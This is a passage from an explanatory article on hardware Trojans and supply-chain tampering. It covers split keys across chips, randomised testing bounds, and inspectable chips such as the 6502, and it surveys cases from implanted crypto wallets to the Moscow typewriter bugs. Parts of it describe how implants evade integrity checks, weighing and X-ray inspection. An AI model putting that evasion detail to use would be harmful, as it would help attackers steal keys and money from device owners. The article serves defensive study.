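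In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis and colleagues used this idea to build a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them on its owner's behalf, with more than a hundred off-the-shelf security chips. Splitting the key added less than 1% to the computing time for decryption and signing. An attacker needs every part of the key, so one honest chip in the group is enough to protect it. This is a much weaker assumption than the honest majority that voting requires, and buying from several vendors makes it more plausible.

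However, any chip in the group can stop the whole group by not doing its part. Splitting the same key separately among a second group of chips solves this, but it gives the attacker two groups to choose from.

### Random tests before limited use

Adding the results works because the mathematics of public-key cryptography is simple. An ordinary cipher needs a more complicated scheme called multi-party computation, in which the chips exchange messages as they work. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) uses multi-party computation to turn any circuit into one that resists Trojans, and quantifies that resistance.

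The first step is to hide the input *x* from the chips. A small trusted circuit picks a random number *r*, then sends *r* to one chip and *x* XOR *r* to another. Each number is completely random by itself, so an attacker who submits the secret 64-bit value can't make either chip receive it. On any run, each chip has a 1 in 2^64 chance of receiving it by accident.

The remaining Trojans are those that count how many times the chip is used. A chip with one might work correctly a thousand times and then fail. Hiding the inputs makes real use look the same as a test, so the chip can't detect when testing ends. The buyer can use this by testing the chip a random number of times.

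A simplified calculation shows how the bound works. Suppose the buyer picks a secret number of tests between 0 and *t* − 1, runs that many, and then uses the chip *n* times. If the chip first misbehaves on run *k*, the attack succeeds only if run *k* falls within the *n* uses. At most *n* of the *t* possible test lengths make that happen, so:

chance of a successful attack ≤ *n* / *t*

With a million uses and *t* equal to a billion, the chance is at most 0.1%. The average test would take about 83 minutes at 100,000 runs a second.

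Dziembowski and colleagues call their technique testing amplification, because combining several copies of the circuit makes the guarantee much stronger. The buyer tests each copy a different random number of times and then takes a majority vote. With five copies, at least three must fail during use, and there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five:

10 × (0.001)³ = 10^-8

The chance of a successful attack is now at most one in 100 million, and it falls exponentially as the buyer adds copies. One foundry can make all the copies without weakening this bound, because it doesn't know how many tests each copy will get. This is a big improvement for voting, which otherwise requires trusting that rival makers won't collude. A 2020 correction fixed an error in the statement of the first theorem, so the revised version is the one to use for exact figures.

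The chips must not be able to communicate except through the permitted connections, or they could pool their random numbers and recover the input. They also must not have any other way of telling a test from real use. A chip with a battery-powered clock could pass every test and then misbehave on a set date, and one with a radio receiver could misbehave when an attacker sent a signal. The guarantee ends after *n* uses, so it suits a device that signs a few certificates a day better than one that encrypts a busy network link.

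Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built a prototype in 2018 from several commercial FPGAs on a custom circuit board. Communication between the chips was the main burden, so they compared ciphers to find ones that needed fewer messages. They report realistic speeds for high-security applications and confirm that the circuit needs only a few trusted gates, to split the inputs and combine the results.

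### Parts simple enough to inspect

Proof checkers, voters and input splitters must be trustworthy, but they can be small and slow, so the buyer can choose parts that are easy to inspect or that nobody had a reason to tamper with.

One option is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits are configured after manufacture, so the foundry doesn't know which part, if any, will handle a key. Huang used this approach in Precursor, a handheld device for storing secrets. Its processor is a design that the owner can read and load into an FPGA. The owner can also rearrange the design before loading it, so that a Trojan placed at one location misses the circuit it was meant to attack.

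A foundry could still attack the circuits that load the design and connect the FPGA to its pins, because they are in the same place on every copy. The owner also depends on the software that converts the design into settings for the FPGA. An FPGA is slower and uses more power than a dedicated chip, but that matters little for a voter.

Another option is to use a chip made too long ago for anyone to have planned the attack. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser proposed this for arms control. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. Both sides therefore need a device that takes the measurements and shows only a yes or no. The host country worries that the device will leak the measurements, while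 the inspectors worry that it will show a yes for a fake.

Their prototype uses the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an optical microscope. Its designers couldn't have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads more than 40 years later, so a Trojan for that purpose is very unlikely in a genuine chip. Somebody could still make a counterfeit, but the two sides could guard against that by collecting old chips from many sources, choosing some at random and opening a sample. Inspecting 3,500 transistors is much more practical than inspecting billions. Wahby and colleagues mention a similar option, which is to use a processor made before Trojans became a concern as their trusted chip.

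A 6502 can compare two radiation measurements, but it is far too slow for most modern tasks. For those, some designers want new chips that the public can inspect. Publishing the source code alone isn't enough, because chips have no equivalent of a software hash. Huang, a longtime advocate of open-source hardware, describes being bothered by this gap between openness and trust in a talk transcribed by Amara.

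The Baochip-1x has open RTL, which helps its owner check for hidden memory. A malicious maker could add memory that appears only after software writes the right sequence of words to a register. According to bunniestudios, Huang's website, finding it by searching the chip's addresses would be practically impossible, and its effect on power use would be lost among normal manufacturing differences. But memory takes up space, so an infrared photograph can set an upper limit on how much the chip contains. If that limit matches the amount in the RTL, the owner can overwrite all of the memory and be fairly confident that no malicious program is left in it. The photograph wouldn't rule out a few extra gates.

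Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues that published code without a physical blueprint does not permit inspection. This is true of the silicon, because an inspector has to compare photographs of a chip with its layout. Buterin is also willing to accept secure chips that are ten or more times less efficient.

Publishing a layout is difficult because foundries usually keep their process details confidential. In December 2022, Huang wrote on bunniestudios that an effort by Google and eFabless to open these details, down to the transistors, covered only processes of 90 to 180 nm. Wahby and colleagues use a rule of thumb that energy use grows with the cube of the feature size. By that rule, a 90 nm chip would use about 2,000 times as much energy as a 7 nm chip for the same work. The rule probably exaggerates the difference, since the names of recent processes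 no longer match real dimensions. Even so, a buyer limited to those older processes would probably have to accept much more than ten times the energy use.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. A device that signs a few messages a day, or a monitor that reads a water tank's level once a minute, uses so little energy that even a factor of 1,000 might not matter. For a data centre full of AI accelerators, a factor of ten would mean ten times the electricity for the same work.

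## What do known cases of tampered hardware show about the checks?

Hardware wallets are small devices that hold the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency, and people buy them because they don't trust an ordinary computer with the job. During setup, the wallet's screen shows a recovery phrase, often of 24 words, and anyone who learns the phrase can take the money. On 9 October 2026, thieves emptied accounts belonging to people who had bought wallets made by the French company Ledger from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in South-East Asia. Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, gives the lower estimate of the loss. The research company Bitquery counted about 315 accounts and $102 million, according to Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*

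Ledger's security team examined affected wallets and found added circuitry that read the screen. The circuitry recognised the recovery phrase during setup and sent it over a mobile network, according to the company's statement in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026). Ledger then offered X-ray inspection.

Its Czech competitor Trezor asked its own CryptoBilis customers to come forward, and 48 did. By 12 November, Trezor had confirmed similar implants in three Safe 5 wallets, one in the laboratory and two from owners' photographs of the inside, according to the Taiwanese news report *Trezor證實3台Safe 5遭植入竊密電路板 經銷商網路砍掉約8成* (品傳媒, 2026). Fikar's *Trezor potvrdil čtyři zařízení s implantátem od CryptoBilis* counts four because it adds an October case that Trezor already includes in its three. Three in 48 is a poor guide to the rate among all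 buyers, because the customers volunteered.

The Trezor implant was an extra board between the main board and the screen. It only recorded signals sent to the screen, and left the wallet's software and its secure element, a tamper-resistant chip, unchanged. Checking either one would have found nothing wrong. The first owner to report an implant had noticed a difference in weight, but Trezor warned that weighing is unreliable, according to 品傳媒's *Trezor Safe 5傳遭植入竊密模組 官方籲CryptoBilis買家盡速換錢包* (2026). The company also concedes that a well-made implant is hard to spot even when compared with reference photographs. Its software update changes the order of the commands sent to the screen, so the known implants no longer detect when to start recording. A new implant could presumably be designed to work with the changed order.

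The evidence about what the attackers added is strong, but nobody has established where they added it or who they were. Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned wallets. A German customer who reported implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain suspected Ledger's own supply chain, because a shop employee had told him that returns go back to Ledger. EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reports that on 30 November Ledger was still investigating cases in Germany and the United Arab Emirates and had no confirmed case from its own website.

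### Wallets with a replaced chip

In slides titled *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, the hardware hacker Joe Grand traces the first warning sign to a Reddit post from August 2025 (Grand, 2026). He found implants in four Ledger devices from unauthorised sellers and told Ledger in March 2026.

Grand also found two older Trezors in which somebody had replaced the main chip. Zetter (2026), in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, explains that the new chip picked one of about a dozen recovery phrases that the attackers already knew, instead of generating a random one. In one of the two wallets, the attackers had also added a memory card with a copy of the genuine software. Trezor thought they did this so that the altered wallet would pass the integrity check.

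Kaspersky's *Case study* describes an earlier wallet of this kind, with 20 stored phrases. An owner could add a password, but the wallet used only the first character. That left 64 possibilities, including no password, so the attackers had to try at most 20 × 64 = 1,280 combinations. A single phrase would have looked normal, but if the wallet chose among the 20 at random, an owner who set it up six times would have had a 56% chance of seeing a phrase repeat. Repeating the setup could therefore have exposed the fraud, but an owner has no reason to do that with a wallet that seems to work.

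Opening the case is often enough to reveal tampering. Roy's *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets* describes a counterfeit with added Wi-Fi and Bluetooth parts and a chip with its markings scraped off.

### Typewriters and pagers

The best-documented older case is Project Gunman. In 1984, after an ally found a bug in its own equipment, NSA shipped home about 11 tons of electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow to examine it. According to Sharon Maneki's official history, *Learning from the Enemy*, a technician X-raying a typewriter saw circuitry inside a metal bar that should have been solid. NSA found 16 bugged typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio.

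Some of the typewriter bugs had been in place since 1976. Security sweeps had missed them because they transmitted close to the frequencies of local television stations, and because the Soviet operators could switch them off remotely. A dormant Trojan evades factory tests in much the same way. X-rays worked because they could detect the bugs even when they were off. The Soviets probably reached the typewriters while they were in transit, although the history doesn't establish exactly when.

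In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, followed a day later by walkie-talkies, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. The armed group Hezbollah had bought the devices, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The attackers controlled the supply of the whole product. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style security scanners without setting off an alarm. The attackers had also created web pages that gave the product a plausible commercial history, so a background check would have turned up what a buyer expected to see.

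### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards at factories working for the American company Supermicro. Citing 17 unnamed sources, the magazine said that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that a testing firm had found one of the chips while examining servers for Amazon.

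Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report of malicious hardware on Supermicro boards, in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards, including types Apple and Amazon had bought, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro again rejected.

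Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, showed that the attack is technically possible by demonstrating a small implant on a Supermicro board in December 2018. The outside firm worked for Supermicro and tested only a sample, so its result doesn't rule out a few altered boards. But the report remains unconfirmed, because nobody has publicly produced an implant, which any competent laboratory could photograph.

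### Hidden access in the design

In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold for military and other uses. They extracted a secret key by sending commands to the chip's test port and measuring tiny variations in its power use. They reported that the key unlocked undocumented functions that an attacker could use to read or change a protected design.

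Microsemi, which owned the product line, replied that it had built in no feature for bypassing a customer's security. It described the access as an internal test facility that was disabled in shipped chips and opened only with the customer's own passcode, and said customers could choose a setting that turned passcodes off. The paper contained no evidence to support the news stories that blamed China, and a test function left behind by the designer is a more ordinary explanation. The motive matters less to the owner of a protected design, because an outsider with the key can use a forgotten test function just as well as a deliberate backdoor.

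In 2018, Christopher Domas reported that some VIA C3 processors, sold in the early 2000s, had a second, hidden set of instructions, which he had found using patents and automated tests. A program that switched it on could bypass the barrier between ordinary software and the operating system. Switching it on normally required full privileges, but Domas reported that some machines came with it already on. He called it a backdoor. Critics pointed out that VIA had mentioned an alternate instruction set for testing and special uses in its data sheet, and had invited customers with a good reason to ask for details. That makes a secret plot unlikely, although few owners would have understood the risk from such a brief mention.

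Either feature could pass a comparison with the layout and, unless the specification ruled it out, the proofs against the RTL.

The allegations about Nvidia's H20 AI chip also concern its designer. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and unnamed experts who considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia answered that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

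The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. The lawmakers' proposal gave China a reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the H20 had such a function. A buyer who distrusts Nvidia can't rely on its denial. A photograph of the chip wouldn't settle the question either, because without the design files an analyst would have to work out the purpose of roughly 80 billion transistors.

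### No confirmed case from a foundry

One confirmed case involves a malicious designer. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. Weaknesses in the machines let the agencies read many customers' messages. The reporting relied on the agencies' internal histories. A few customers and employees grew suspicious, but the operation continued for decades.

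| Case | Where the change entered | What exposed it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoBilis wallets | Unknown | Thefts, then examination of the wallets | Strong on the implants, none on the culprits |
| Moscow typewriters | Probably in transit | An ally's warning, then X-rays | Strong |
| Pagers | Supply of the whole product | The explosions | Strong |
| Crypto AG | Design | Internal histories | Strong |
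| Supermicro boards | Board assembly, allegedly | Unnamed sources | Disputed |
| ProASIC3 | Design | Power measurements | Test access acknowledged, purpose disputed |
| VIA C3 | Design | Patents and automated tests | Feature real, malice unlikely |
| H20 | Design, allegedly | Nothing so far | No technical evidence |

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious change made inside a foundry. Researchers designed the working examples, such as the capacitor trigger in A2, for experiments. Perhaps the closest thing to an allegation is a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, which repeated speculation that a hidden switch had disabled Syrian radar before an Israeli air strike in 2007. The article also quoted an anonymous contractor who said that a European chip maker had built such switches into its processors, but no one has produced such a chip as evidence.

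In the confirmed cases, missing money or a warning from outside usually raised suspicion first, and an inspection then showed what had happened. Equivalence checking, fingerprinting and electron microscopy exposed none of these cases.

### How much the silence proves

The lack of a known foundry case is reassuring only to the extent that a real one would have become public. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 10% chance that at least one foundry has shipped a Trojan. If such a Trojan had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of any report should lower the analyst's estimate to about 1%. If it had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 9.9%.

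The true figure is probably much nearer the low end. Buyers rarely open chips, checking a sample can easily miss a few altered ones, and published reverse engineering lags well behind the newest processes. Government laboratories may have found cases and kept them secret to protect their methods or avoid alerting the attacker. A Trojan that steals secrets also gives its victim less reason to look than one that steals money. The wallet owners knew within days that something was wrong, while the typewriters in Moscow transmitted undetected for years.

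The record of tampered hardware includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably overstates how often attackers use crude methods. It can show that tampering with finished products is a real threat, but not how often attackers tamper with silicon.

### Cheaper ways in

Foundry attacks are still probably rarer than tampering later in the supply chain, because most attackers don't need them. Someone who alters a mask has to act months before the chip reaches a customer, without knowing who will get which copy. An attacker who intercepts a parcel knows who it is addressed to and has to change only one device.

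An internal NSA report from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on. Tampering with firmware, the software built into a device, can be even easier because an attacker may be able to do it remotely. In 2015, security researchers described a hacking group that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from several major brands, so that its malware survived even when the owner erased the disk.

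Ordinary fraud shows how open the resale market is to bad chips. In 2012, a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, covering more than a million parts. Most were probably old or relabelled chips without Trojans, sold for profit. But a seller who can pass off a worn-out chip as new could also pass off a malicious one.

A buyer with a limited budget should therefore start by checking the device's route from the factory and looking inside the case, before paying for an electron microscope. The order may be different for a government or an AI company that a rival state would spend years attacking. Attackers also adapt to checks. According to Zetter, the implants first turned up in wallets from short-lived online sellers and later in wallets from authorised ones, and the newer implants were harder to detect. Routine X-rays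 would expose an extra board but might miss a replacement chip of the same size and shape, and the two older Trezors show that some attackers already know how to fit one.
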